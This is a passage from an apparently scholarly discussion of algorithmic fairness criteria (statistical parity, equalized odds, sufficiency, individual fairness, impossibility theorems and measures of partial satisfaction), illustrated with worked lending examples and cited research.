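|---|---|
| Ŷ ⫫ S | Statistical parity |
| Ŷ ⫫ S, given some of X | Conditional statistical parity |
| Ŷ ⫫ S, given Y | Equalized odds; equal false positive rates; equal false negative rates; equal average scores among people with a positive outcome; the same for a negative outcome |
| Y ⫫ S, given Ŷ | Conditional use accuracy equality; predictive parity; calibration; well-calibration |
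| None of these | Overall accuracy equality; treatment equality; three definitions that compare individuals; four that use causal graphs |

Some of these definitions are only part of a condition. Predictive parity, for instance, requires equal repayment rates among approved applicants but not among those who were refused. Well-calibration is slightly stronger than sufficiency because it also requires that 80% of people with a score of 0.8 repay. Barocas and colleagues show that relabelling scores that satisfy sufficiency is enough to make them well-calibrated.

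Verma and Rubin trained a logistic regression model on the German Credit data and compared its predictions for married or divorced men and women. They found it fair by some definitions and unfair by others. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because some definitions are parts of others. The model passed the test of equal false negative rates, which were 14% for both sexes. It failed equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, because those were 70% for men and 55% for women. It also passed predictive parity (73% against 74%) but failed the full sufficiency condition, because predictions of bad credit were wrong much more often for men. Some of the passes also depend on an unstated tolerance. Verma and Rubin treat a three-point gap as minor but count a six-point gap in selection rates as a failure.

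Measuring one part of a fairness condition can't show that the whole condition holds. This model had no gap in false negative rates, but it still violated equalized odds, so anyone who relied on a consequence of equalized odds would have been misled.

Overall accuracy equality requires predictions to be correct equally often in both groups. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, place it with equalized odds, but equalized odds doesn't guarantee it. The lender in the table above satisfies equalized odds, yet if we treat approval as a prediction of repayment, its predictions are correct for 74% of group 1 and 76% of group 0. Caton and Haas describe accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions, but their formula adds the rates of correct predictions for positive and negative outcomes, and that sum would be the same for both groups here.

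Treatment equality, which requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in both groups, also doesn't follow from equalized odds. The ratio of the counts is 90 to 40 for group 1 and 60 to 60 for group 0. Caton and Haas instead use a ratio of error rates, which is equal across groups whenever equalized odds holds.

Both definitions can still be written as independence conditions. Overall accuracy equality requires that whether a prediction is correct be independent of group. Treatment equality, in terms of counts, requires that the type of mistake be independent of group among wrong predictions. The three main criteria are therefore the most common independence conditions, but not the only ones.

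### Individual fairness as an independence condition

Kamishima uses criteria to restate the principle of treating like cases alike, which he traces to Aristotle. He takes a person's non-sensitive features, X, to represent the individual, and requires that two people with the same features have the same chances whatever their group:

Pr[Ŷ | S, X] = Pr[Ŷ | X], or Ŷ ⫫ S | X

This is the parity condition applied separately to each set of people who share the same features, so he calls it *individual statistical parity*. If income is the only feature in X, the lender that looked only at income satisfies it, even though that lender violates ordinary parity by ten points.

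The same step gives individual versions of the other two criteria:

Individual equalized odds: Ŷ ⫫ S | Y, X

Individual sufficiency: Y ⫫ S | Ŷ, X

In this approach, treating people alike means making errors about them at similar rates. Kamishima sees two advantages. The approach combines individual fairness with criteria that had applied only to groups, and developers can use the resulting conditions during or after training, not just when preparing the data.

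However, the new conditions add little for a system that doesn't use S. If a decision depends only on X and perhaps a random draw, group can't affect it once X is fixed, so individual parity and individual equalized odds hold automatically. Individual sufficiency reduces to Y ⫫ S | X, which means that among people with the same features, outcomes are independent of group. Whether this is true depends on the applicants, and changing such a system can't affect it.

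The conditions also don't detect proxies. A lender that uses postcodes as a substitute for race satisfies individual parity as long as postcode is part of X. Verma and Rubin overlook this. They remove gender from their model, switch the gender in each applicant's record, find that no prediction changes, and conclude that no other feature acts as a proxy for gender. But changing only gender can't affect the predictions of a model that doesn't use it, so the result would have been the same however strong the proxies were.

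Kamishima raises another problem with his own condition, which counts two people as alike only if their features are exactly the same. This works for features with only a few categories, but with a continuous feature such as income, almost no two applicants match. He suggests a softer version, in which parity holds with high probability among people close to a given individual.

### Comparison with Dwork and colleagues' condition

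Kamishima presents his condition as compatible with an earlier one from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They start from a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1, which states how different two people are for the task at hand. A classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome. It must satisfy this inequality for every pair of people:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

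D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. With yes-or-no decisions and total variation distance, D is the difference in the chance of approval. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most five percentage points.

Kamishima argues that his formalization is compatible with that of Dwork and colleagues because both satisfy fairness through unawareness, which means leaving S out of the model. His own condition has the same formula as unawareness. He says that Dwork and colleagues' method also satisfies unawareness because their distance takes no account of sensitive information.

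This shows at most that a system can satisfy both conditions, which aren't equivalent. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least $50,000 and refuses everyone else. It satisfies Kamishima's condition, because group plays no part in its decisions. But it approves someone who earns $50,000 and refuses someone who earns $49,999, which violates the inequality under any distance that puts the two close together.

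The implication can also fail in the other direction, because Dwork and colleagues don't require the distance to ignore group. They allow for an adjusted distance, which they compare with adding points to disadvantaged students' test scores. Two people with identical features but different groups could then be some distance apart and be treated differently. The "awareness" in their title comes from the distance, and one of their examples against parity involves errors caused by ignoring group membership. If the most able students in one group usually study engineering and those in the other usually study economics, an employer that ignores group may misread both degrees.

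The two conditions coincide when the distance is 0 for people with identical non-sensitive features and 1 for everyone else. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the inequality restricts only the pairs at distance 0, who must get equal chances, as Kamishima's condition requires. Verma and Rubin use the same distance as one of their examples, and found that 8.8% of the applicants they tested got a different prediction when only gender changed.

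They also tried a distance based on age, the difference in years divided by 56, using copies of each applicant that differed only in age. None of the copies five years apart violated the condition, but 6.7% of those 25 years apart did. The result therefore depends heavily on the distance, which somebody has to choose. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of Barocas and colleagues' book, points out that an employer could count applicants as similar because they would accept the same low salary. Dwork and colleagues want the distance to be public and open to revision, perhaps set by a regulator, and concede that justifying it is among the hardest parts of their approach.

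Kamishima's restatement considers only exact matches, so it doesn't require a choice of distance. His softer version would require one, because he would have to say who counts as close. Individual fairness therefore fits poorly in a discussion that leaves measures out, since the criterion itself contains a measure of how different two people are.

The distance also determines how far individual fairness allows groups to differ. Dwork and colleagues show that their condition guarantees parity between two groups only if the *Earthmover distance* between them is small. This is the smallest average distance people in one group would have to move for both groups to have the same distribution. With the all-or-nothing distance, the Earthmover distance equals the total variation distance. In the income example, a lender that treated like cases alike could therefore still produce a gap of 20 points.

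### The moral case for and against statistical parity

A company can satisfy parity by selecting carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Suppose it considers 500 people from each group, half of whom would do the job well, and hires 200 from each. It chooses carefully from group 1, and all 200 do the job well, but it chooses at random from group 0, so only about 100 do. Barocas and colleagues observe that group 0 will appear to perform worse, which gives it a bad track record. They add that this can happen without malice, if the company has mostly hired from group 1 and understands that group's applicants better. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls the problem "laziness" and describes parity as particularly easy to game.

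Using a different measure of statistical parity wouldn't reveal the problem, because the selection rate is 40% in both groups and every sound measure therefore takes its fair value. The hiring does violate another criterion, equalized odds, because among people who would do the job well, the company hired 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 0.

The example also shows that parity doesn't imply conditional parity. If the company recorded each applicant's ability, its decisions would satisfy parity overall but violate it among equally able applicants. Barocas and colleagues list conditional statistical parity as a relaxation of parity, but strictly speaking neither condition implies the other.

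Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examines the arguments against parity from two influential papers, one of them by Dwork and colleagues, and finds the case "rather weak". He argues that parity plays a distinctive role in judgments of fairness. Dwork and colleagues conclude from their own examples that meeting parity isn't enough for fairness. The hiring example shows the same thing, but it doesn't show that violating parity is acceptable, so it supports Räz to some extent. Barocas and colleagues also say that similar arguments apply to other statistical criteria.

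A stronger objection is that parity can be the wrong goal when groups differ in ways that matter to the decision. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) reports the common complaints that parity is not meritocratic and reduces efficiency, and adds that imposing it may discriminate against qualified candidates when other attributes justify the gap between groups.

Barocas and colleagues used credit scores for 174,047 people and set cut-offs that gave each racial group the same approval rate. The false positive rate for Black applicants was then more than three times that for Asian applicants. A false positive here is someone who is approved and then falls seriously behind on payments, which can hurt the borrower as well as the lender. The researchers could adjust only the cut-offs, not the score itself, so they caution that this kind of analysis may underestimate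 the profit a lender could make under each criterion.

The objection assumes that the recorded differences are accurate and that it is fair to act on them. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss a case in which women have worse repayment records than men. The records may be misleading because banks gave men more time to pay, which the paper calls *measurement bias*. Or repayment may really be harder for women because they are more often single parents. The paper calls this *life's bias*, meaning circumstances that stop people with equal potential from developing equal abilities.

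This suggests that decision makers should enforce parity if and only if the groups were born with equal potential and the differences come from measurement bias or unjust life's bias. Hertweck and colleagues regard this rule as the most natural moral reading of earlier work, but give a counterexample to each half of it.

In the first example, poor mothers live near polluting factories because of discrimination, so their children are more likely to have a severe congenital disorder. A treatment before birth cures the disorder but causes recurring migraines. A perfectly accurate test identifies which pregnancies need it. The difference in disorder rates between the groups is unjust, so the rule calls for equal treatment rates. But that would mean either withholding the cure from a child who needs it or treating a child who doesn't, who would then have migraines for no benefit. Nobody, including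 the group that suffered the injustice, has any reason to prefer that.

In the second example, rescue drones are sent out after a flood. They save more lives in the crowded city, where one group mostly lives, than in the suburbs, where the other group mostly lives, so the first group is perhaps ten times as likely to be rescued. No injustice led people to live where they do, yet Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has an equal claim to rescue and that parity should count.

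The first example is a convincing objection to a universal rule, but it involves a treatment that people want only if they need it. Loans and jobs are different, because most people who are refused would rather have been accepted. The second example is weaker, as Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge. They would accept a compromise between parity and the number of lives saved, so the example shows that parity matters to some degree, but not that rescuers must achieve it. They conclude that whether to enforce parity depends on its effects on people as well as the causes of the difference. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) extends their framework to include the benefits and harms of predicted outcomes.

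In Hertweck and Heitz's practical version of this conclusion, parity makes sense when unjust circumstances caused the differences in people's features and enforcing parity at least doesn't harm the group that is already worse off. People can debate both conditions without deciding whether to measure parity by a difference, a ratio or mutual information.

### What observed independence leaves out

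Parity, equalized odds and sufficiency depend only on how often each combination of group, decision and outcome occurs. Barocas and colleagues call such criteria *observational*. They are easy to check from records, but identical records from two systems can have different causes.

Suppose two employers each require a university degree, which more people in group 1 have. One needs graduates for the work, while the other doesn't and chose the requirement to keep group 0 out. If they have the same applicants and hire the same people, every observational criterion gives the same result for both. Both may also satisfy parity among applicants with the same education. Barocas and colleagues therefore warn against comparing people who share the feature that a decision maker uses to discriminate.

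Causal definitions are meant to capture such differences. Under *counterfactual fairness*, for example, a decision is fair if the person would have received the same one had they belonged to another group. This differs from comparing them with someone in that group who has the same features, because belonging to another group might also have changed the person's education or income.

Causal definitions need a model of what influences what, and often a judgment about which influences are acceptable. Verma and Rubin draw a graph in which gender affects both the amount of credit people request and how long they have been employed. They assume the effect on the amount is harmless and that length of employment acts as a proxy for gender. One of their four causal definitions classes the route through employment as discrimination, but they note that another could treat it as legitimate, since a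 lender may have good reason to consider how long someone has worked. It isn't possible to determine from the loan records alone which classification is right.

Kamishima sets counterfactual fairness aside and discusses only what he calls association-based fairness. He connects this choice to a philosophical question about what it means for discrimination to make someone worse off. Counterfactual fairness compares people's situation with what it would have been without the discrimination, while association-based fairness compares it with a just outcome. An independence condition is one way to describe that just outcome, but checking it doesn't show why a system falls short.

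## What does it mean to satisfy a criterion in part?

A system satisfies a criterion in part when, by some measure, it comes close to meeting the criterion but does not meet it exactly. This matters because, when groups have different base rates, no system can exactly meet any two of statistical parity, equalized odds and sufficiency, outside a few special cases. It may still come close to both. The remaining gap has no moral meaning until someone specifies what it measures, which could be lost loans, harm, information about people's group, or only the strength of the evidence of a departure.

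### The impossibility results

In the version of Table A that includes outcomes, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 would repay. These are the groups' base rates, b₁ and b₀. Suppose a lender satisfies equalized odds, so that in both groups it approves a share t of the people who would repay and a share f of those who would default. A group with base rate b then has a selection rate of bt + (1 − b)f, and subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives:

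p₁ − p₀ = (b₁ − b₀) · (t − f)

Parity requires the left side to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or t equals f. If t equals f, the lender is as likely to approve a defaulter as a repayer, so its decisions are no better than random at separating the two. The proof assumes that decisions and outcomes are yes-or-no and that the recorded outcomes are correct.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* reaches the same result and illustrates it with a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. About 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. If the bank selects 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't in each group, it selects 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young workers. It can lower both rates to 30% and still select 70% of the repayers in each group, but only by selecting 10% of the experienced workers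 who wouldn't repay and 26% of the young workers who wouldn't.

The paper concludes that anyone who must satisfy both criteria has to select at random. This is true if the criteria must be satisfied exactly, but not if a small departure is allowed. If the bank's selection rates may differ by five points, t can exceed f by up to 21 points under equalized odds, which makes the classifier poor but better than random selection. The paper also advises checking base rates before relying on parity. It notes that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a parity test for profiling systems without mentioning error rates.

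Parity and sufficiency conflict even more directly. Suppose both groups have selection rate r, and that in both groups a share v of approved applicants and a share w of refused ones would repay. Each group's base rate is then rv + (1 − r)w, so both criteria can hold only if the base rates are equal. If they differ, even a lottery cannot satisfy both here.

Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that a lender can satisfy both statistical parity and predictive parity, the part of sufficiency that covers only approved applicants. When base rates differ, however, doing so means treating the two groups' repayers unequally. If 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 would repay, the lender would have to approve 1.5 times as large a share of group 0's repayers as of group 1's.

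Equalized odds and sufficiency can hold together only if base rates are equal or predictions are perfect (or exactly backwards). Among approved applicants, the odds of repayment are the group's base-rate odds multiplied by t/f, and equalized odds requires t/f to be the same in both groups. If the base-rate odds differ, the odds among approved applicants therefore differ too. For the first lender, they are 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25 in group 1 and 0.67 × 3.5 = 2.33 in group 0, or repayment rates of 84% and 70%.

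Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores. They require calibration, so that scores match actual repayment rates in each group, and also "balance", which means that repayers have the same average score in both groups, and so do defaulters. Write h for the repayers' average score and l for the defaulters'. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate:

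b · h + (1 − b) · l = b

Each base rate gives a straight line of possible values for h and l. If two base rates differ, their lines cross only at h = 1 and l = 0, which is perfect prediction.

### How large the violations must be

In their usual form, these theorems rule out exact satisfaction but don't establish how large the violations must be. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if calibration and balance hold to within a small error, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The margin implied by "nearly" shrinks to zero along with the error, but the theorem doesn't specify how wide it is for an error of, say, five points.

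With Table A's base rates, the equation for the average score puts the defaulters' average under calibration at 1.5(1 − h₁) in group 1 and 0.67(1 − h₀) in group 0, where h₁ and h₀ are the repayers' averages. If the groups may differ by at most five points on each average, repayers must average at least 0.90 in group 1 and 0.85 in group 0, which takes a very accurate score. A ten-point tolerance lowers these requirements to 0.80 and 0.70. If the base rates were only five points apart, a five-point tolerance would require no accuracy, because a lender could meet it by giving everyone their own group's base rate as a score.

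Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They argue that practitioners rarely want exact equality and may accept a gap of 2%, 5% or even 10%, depending on the use. They allowed small gaps in false positive rates, false negative rates and the share of selected people who have a positive outcome. Through analysis and experiments on five real datasets, they found large sets of models within those limits, even when base rates differed moderately. There tended to be more such models when a system had to select fewer people. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 datasets that also suggest the trade-offs are less severe in practice than the theorems imply.

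An example shows why selecting few people helps. A cautious lender that approves 30% of repayers and 2% of defaulters in both of Table A's groups satisfies equalized odds exactly. Among the people it approves, 96% in group 1 and 91% in group 0 would repay, a gap of about five points. But among those it refuses, 52% in group 1 and 32% in group 0 would have repaid. Sufficiency covers refused applicants, whereas Bell and colleagues' three conditions don't. This difference explains much of the contrast with Kleinberg and colleagues, whose calibration condition applies to every score, including low ones. An auditor who wants approximate sufficiency should check refused applicants as well as approved ones.

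### Degrees of fairness

Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, ask whether two criteria that can't both hold exactly can still improve together. To find out, they measure the distance from each criterion by mutual information:

Parity gap = I(Ŷ; S)

Equalized odds gap = I(Ŷ; S | Y)

Sufficiency gap = I(Y; S | Ŷ)

In one version of their paper, Hertweck and Räz say that a criterion is "satisfied to degree d" if its gap is at most d. A lower degree is therefore better, and a system that satisfies parity to degree 0.01 also satisfies it to degree 0.02. The gap measures departure from the criterion, and d is the largest gap allowed. In the version they published in 2022, they instead write of a gap "of degree d", which is less likely to mislead.

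They then split two of the gaps into three terms each:

I(Ŷ; S | Y) = − I(Y; Ŷ) + I(Y; Ŷ | S) + I(Ŷ; S)

I(Y; S | Ŷ) = − I(Y; Ŷ) + I(Y; Ŷ | S) + I(S; Y)

They use *accuracy* to mean I(Y; Ŷ), the information that decisions carry about outcomes, not the percentage of correct predictions. The second term, *balance*, is the same information calculated within each group and averaged, and is unrelated to Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions. The last term is the parity gap in the first formula and the *legacy* in the second. The legacy is the information that group membership carries about outcomes, and changing the system's decisions does not alter it.

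The proof uses the chain rule, which lets us add up the information Ŷ carries about Y and S together in either order. Starting with Y gives I(Y; Ŷ) + I(Ŷ; S | Y), and starting with S gives I(Ŷ; S) + I(Y; Ŷ | S). Setting these equal and rearranging produces the first formula. Swapping Y and Ŷ produces the second.

| First lender | Nats |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.1325 |
| Balance | 0.1274 |
| Parity gap | 0.0051 |
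| Legacy | 0.0201 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0 |
| Sufficiency gap | 0.0151 |

Hertweck and Räz describe equalized odds as lying between parity and sufficiency. Equalized odds shares accuracy and balance with sufficiency, and it contains the parity gap as a term. They therefore expected that reducing the gap for one criterion might also reduce the gaps for the criteria next to it.

Subtracting one formula from the other gives a simpler relation:

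parity gap + sufficiency gap = legacy + equalized odds gap

No gap can be negative, so the parity and sufficiency gaps must add up to at least the legacy, which is 0.0201 nats with Table A's base rates, whatever decisions the lender makes. This minimum quantifies the conflict between parity and sufficiency. The first lender's two gaps already add up to the minimum because its equalized odds gap is zero, so any reduction in its parity gap must raise its sufficiency gap by at least as much.

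### The experiments

Hertweck and Räz trained logistic regression models on German Credit (1,000 people, grouped by sex), COMPAS (6,167 people, grouped by race) and Adult (30,162 people, grouped by race). They added one of the three gaps to the training objective as a penalty, with weights from 0 to 100, and measured all three on records held back from training. For this evaluation they divided each gap by the entropy of group membership (conditional on Y for equalized odds and on Ŷ for sufficiency), so that every result lay between 0 and 1.

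| Penalty on | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fell | Fell | Not reported |
| Equalized odds | Fell | Fell on two datasets; on Adult, only with low weights | No reliable fall |
| Sufficiency | Not reported | Fell only on German Credit | Fell slightly; on Adult, only with low weights |

Improving either parity or equalized odds therefore also improved the other, but this was mostly not the case for equalized odds and sufficiency. The paper presents these results as curves with no table of values, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size.

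Hertweck and Räz suggest that the sufficiency penalty did little because ordinary training already brings a model close to sufficiency. They also tried penalizing balance, which appears in both formulas. Balance fell, but so did accuracy, and the two changes seem to have offset each other. Rewarding accuracy directly made little difference, since the model was already being trained for it.

A model can lower both gaps by becoming less informative, so the finding about parity and equalized odds should be read with care. A lottery has no gap on either criterion. Suppose the first lender decided half of its applications by a lottery with a 45% chance of approval, and the rest as before. It would still satisfy equalized odds, and the difference between the groups' selection rates would fall from ten points to five. But it would approve 57.5% of repayers instead of 70%, and 32.5% of defaulters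 instead of 20%. The gap between the groups' repayment rates would widen from 14 points to about 19 among approved applicants, and from 16 to about 19 among refused applicants.

In the experiments, the parity and equalized odds penalties reduced accuracy by comparable amounts, so some of the joint improvement may have come about in this way. It would be fairer to hold accuracy fixed and check whether both gaps still fall. Hertweck and Räz warn that better values don't show that fairness has been achieved "even incrementally". In their example, a bail tool that satisfies parity may still seem unjust to someone who thinks courts shouldn't demand cash bail at all.

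### What a degree could stand for

On Hertweck and Räz's normalized scale, 0 means that a criterion holds and 1 means maximal unfairness. They say the philosophical meaning of the values in between is an open question. The half-lottery, for example, halves the number of extra loans that group 0 would have received at group 1's rate, from 50 to 25, but it cuts mutual information by three-quarters, from 0.0051 to 0.0013 nats. Whether the lender is now half as unfair or a quarter as unfair depends on what the number is supposed to represent.

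| What the degree represents | Measure | Table A | Table B | Possible source of a tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Mean difference × size of group 0 | 50 loans | 20 loans | How many losses a regulator will leave without a remedy |
| Average harm to a group member | Mean difference × harm of one refusal | 0.10 of that harm | 0.04 of that harm | The harm that closing the gap would cause |
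| Relative chances | Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.33 | A convention, such as the four-fifths rule |
| Information about group | Mutual information | 0.0051 nats | 0.0054 nats | A limit on what decisions may disclose |
| Strength of evidence | Chi-squared | 10.10 | 10.42 | The acceptable risk of a false accusation |

A fixed tolerance on rates allows more people to be affected when the group is larger. A five-point limit on the mean difference allows 25 lost loans when group 0 has 500 applicants and 2,500 when it has 50,000. A regulator who cares about the total number of lost loans should therefore set a stricter limit for large lenders, but one who cares about how each lender treats a typical applicant has no reason to do so.

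When most people call one system more unfair than another, they probably mean that it does more harm, but no measure of parity includes harm. These measures are calculated from Ŷ and S in the same way whether the decision concerns jail or an advert. To account for harm, someone has to assign a value to each decision, and that value may depend on Y. For example, the first lender could give group 0 another 50 loans by choosing from the 60 refused applicants who would repay or from the 240 who would default. Selection rates would change by the same amount either way, but a loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off.

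A large gap can even be desirable. Bell and colleagues mention work on deliberately over-representing a marginalized group in a programme that offers help. If a school gives extra tutoring to a group that has had worse teaching, its distance from parity may measure how much it is doing to make up for that teaching.

Relative chances suit a different kind of complaint. Applicants in Table B's group 0 can say that their chances of getting a loan were a third of other applicants'. This complaint is as much about standing as about loss, and it is no weaker when the lender is small and makes few loans.

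Hertweck and Räz's degrees are most naturally read as measuring how much decisions reveal about group membership, but this is seldom what people object to. An applicant whom the first lender refused doesn't complain that the refusal revealed their sex. The reading fits better when group membership is secret and decisions are public, as when a published list of grants might reveal the recipients' religion. Even then, limiting the average amount of information revealed would do little for the few people whose decisions reveal the most, such as Table B's borrowers. For loans and jobs, the reason to use mutual information is that its algebra makes the trade-offs between criteria easy to calculate, not that the quantity itself has moral meaning.

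Strength of evidence isn't a degree of unfairness, because it also depends on the amount of data. But it has the clearest basis for setting a tolerance, because a court or regulator can say what risk of a false accusation it finds acceptable.

### Targets in place of tolerances

Some departures from parity may be justified, and the question is then how large they should be. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2023) base their answer on "business necessity", the legal idea that an employer or lender may use some characteristics because they matter to the work. They trace each causal path from group membership to the prediction, such as the path through income. A path's effect on the prediction must equal its effect on the actual outcome if the path is a business necessity, and must be zero otherwise. Allowing no paths leads to parity, allowing all of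 them leads to sufficiency, and allowing some gives a criterion in between.

Suppose that the whole 20-point gap in repayment in Table A arises through income, and that the law lets lenders use income. The average predicted probability of repayment should then also differ by 20 points. A gap of 10 or 30 points would fail. This requirement is stricter than a tolerance, which would accept any gap below its limit, and it comes with a reason for the required size of the gap. It also needs an agreed causal model and a decision about which causal paths to allow. Plecko and Bareinboim leave that decision to social consensus and the law.

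*Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) offers a method for moving a score continuously between calibration and the two balance conditions. People who favour different criteria can use it to produce a score for any compromise they choose, but they must decide where between the criteria that compromise should lie.

### The same problem with equality

Economists have long had a similar problem with income inequality. They agree that incomes are equal when everyone has the same amount, but they have many indices for measuring inequality, including the Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, apply such indices to algorithms because, in their view, earlier work offered ways to tell whether an algorithm was unfair but no principled way to measure how unfair it was.

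They first give each person a benefit, b, that depends on the decision. For statistical parity, b is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 for an unfavourable one. They then list properties that an index should have. It should be zero when all benefits are equal, ignore who receives which benefit, and stay the same if the population is duplicated. It should also fall when some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. Many indices pass these tests. Speicher and colleagues chose the *generalized entropy* family, which can also be split into inequality between groups and inequality within them, something the Gini index doesn't allow. In their experiments they used this member of the family, where μ is the average benefit and n the number of people:

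E = (1 / 2n) · Σ [ (bᵢ / μ)² − 1 ]

The between-group part is the index recalculated after giving everyone their group's average benefit. The Theil index belongs to the same family and has the same properties, but it leads to a different comparison of the two lenders.

| Inequality in loans | Between groups, Table A | Between groups, Table B | Share of total, Table A | Share of total, Table B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
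| Speicher and colleagues' index | 0.0062 | 0.125 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Theil index | 0.0062 | 0.131 | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Group accounts for about the same share of inequality at both lenders under the first index, where that share equals phi-squared. Under the Theil index, the share is five times as large at the second lender as at the first. The between-group component of each index is zero exactly when parity holds, so the parity condition doesn't determine which index to use, and neither does the list of properties.

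Speicher and colleagues criticise group measures for ignoring group size. They compare two classifiers in a population where 70% of the people with a negative outcome belong to one group. One classifier has a false positive rate of 80% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller, and the other has these rates reversed. The difference is 20 percentage points in both cases, but the between-group index is 0.06 for the first classifier and 0.04 for the second. The variance between the groups is the same for both, but the index divides it by the square of the average benefit, which is higher when the larger group has the lower error rate. The index is a relative measure, like the impact ratio, so the example will not persuade anyone who prefers absolute gaps.

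The within-group part measures inequality between people in the same group, which parity leaves out. It makes up about 99% of the inequality in the first lender's loans. Speicher and colleagues prove that minimizing only the between-group part can increase inequality within groups enough to raise the total, and they found that existing fair-training methods sometimes did this.

To measure unfairness between individuals, Speicher and colleagues use a benefit that takes account of what each person deserved. It is 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved favourable one and 0 for an undeserved refusal. A group's average benefit is therefore its selection rate minus its base rate, plus 1. For the first lender, this is 0.90 in group 1 and 1.00 in group 0. Group 0 has the higher average benefit despite its lower selection rate, because a loan that the borrower can't repay counts as the best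 outcome. Speicher and colleagues accept that the right values depend on the context. A lender that thought such loans harmful would have to choose different values before calculating any index.
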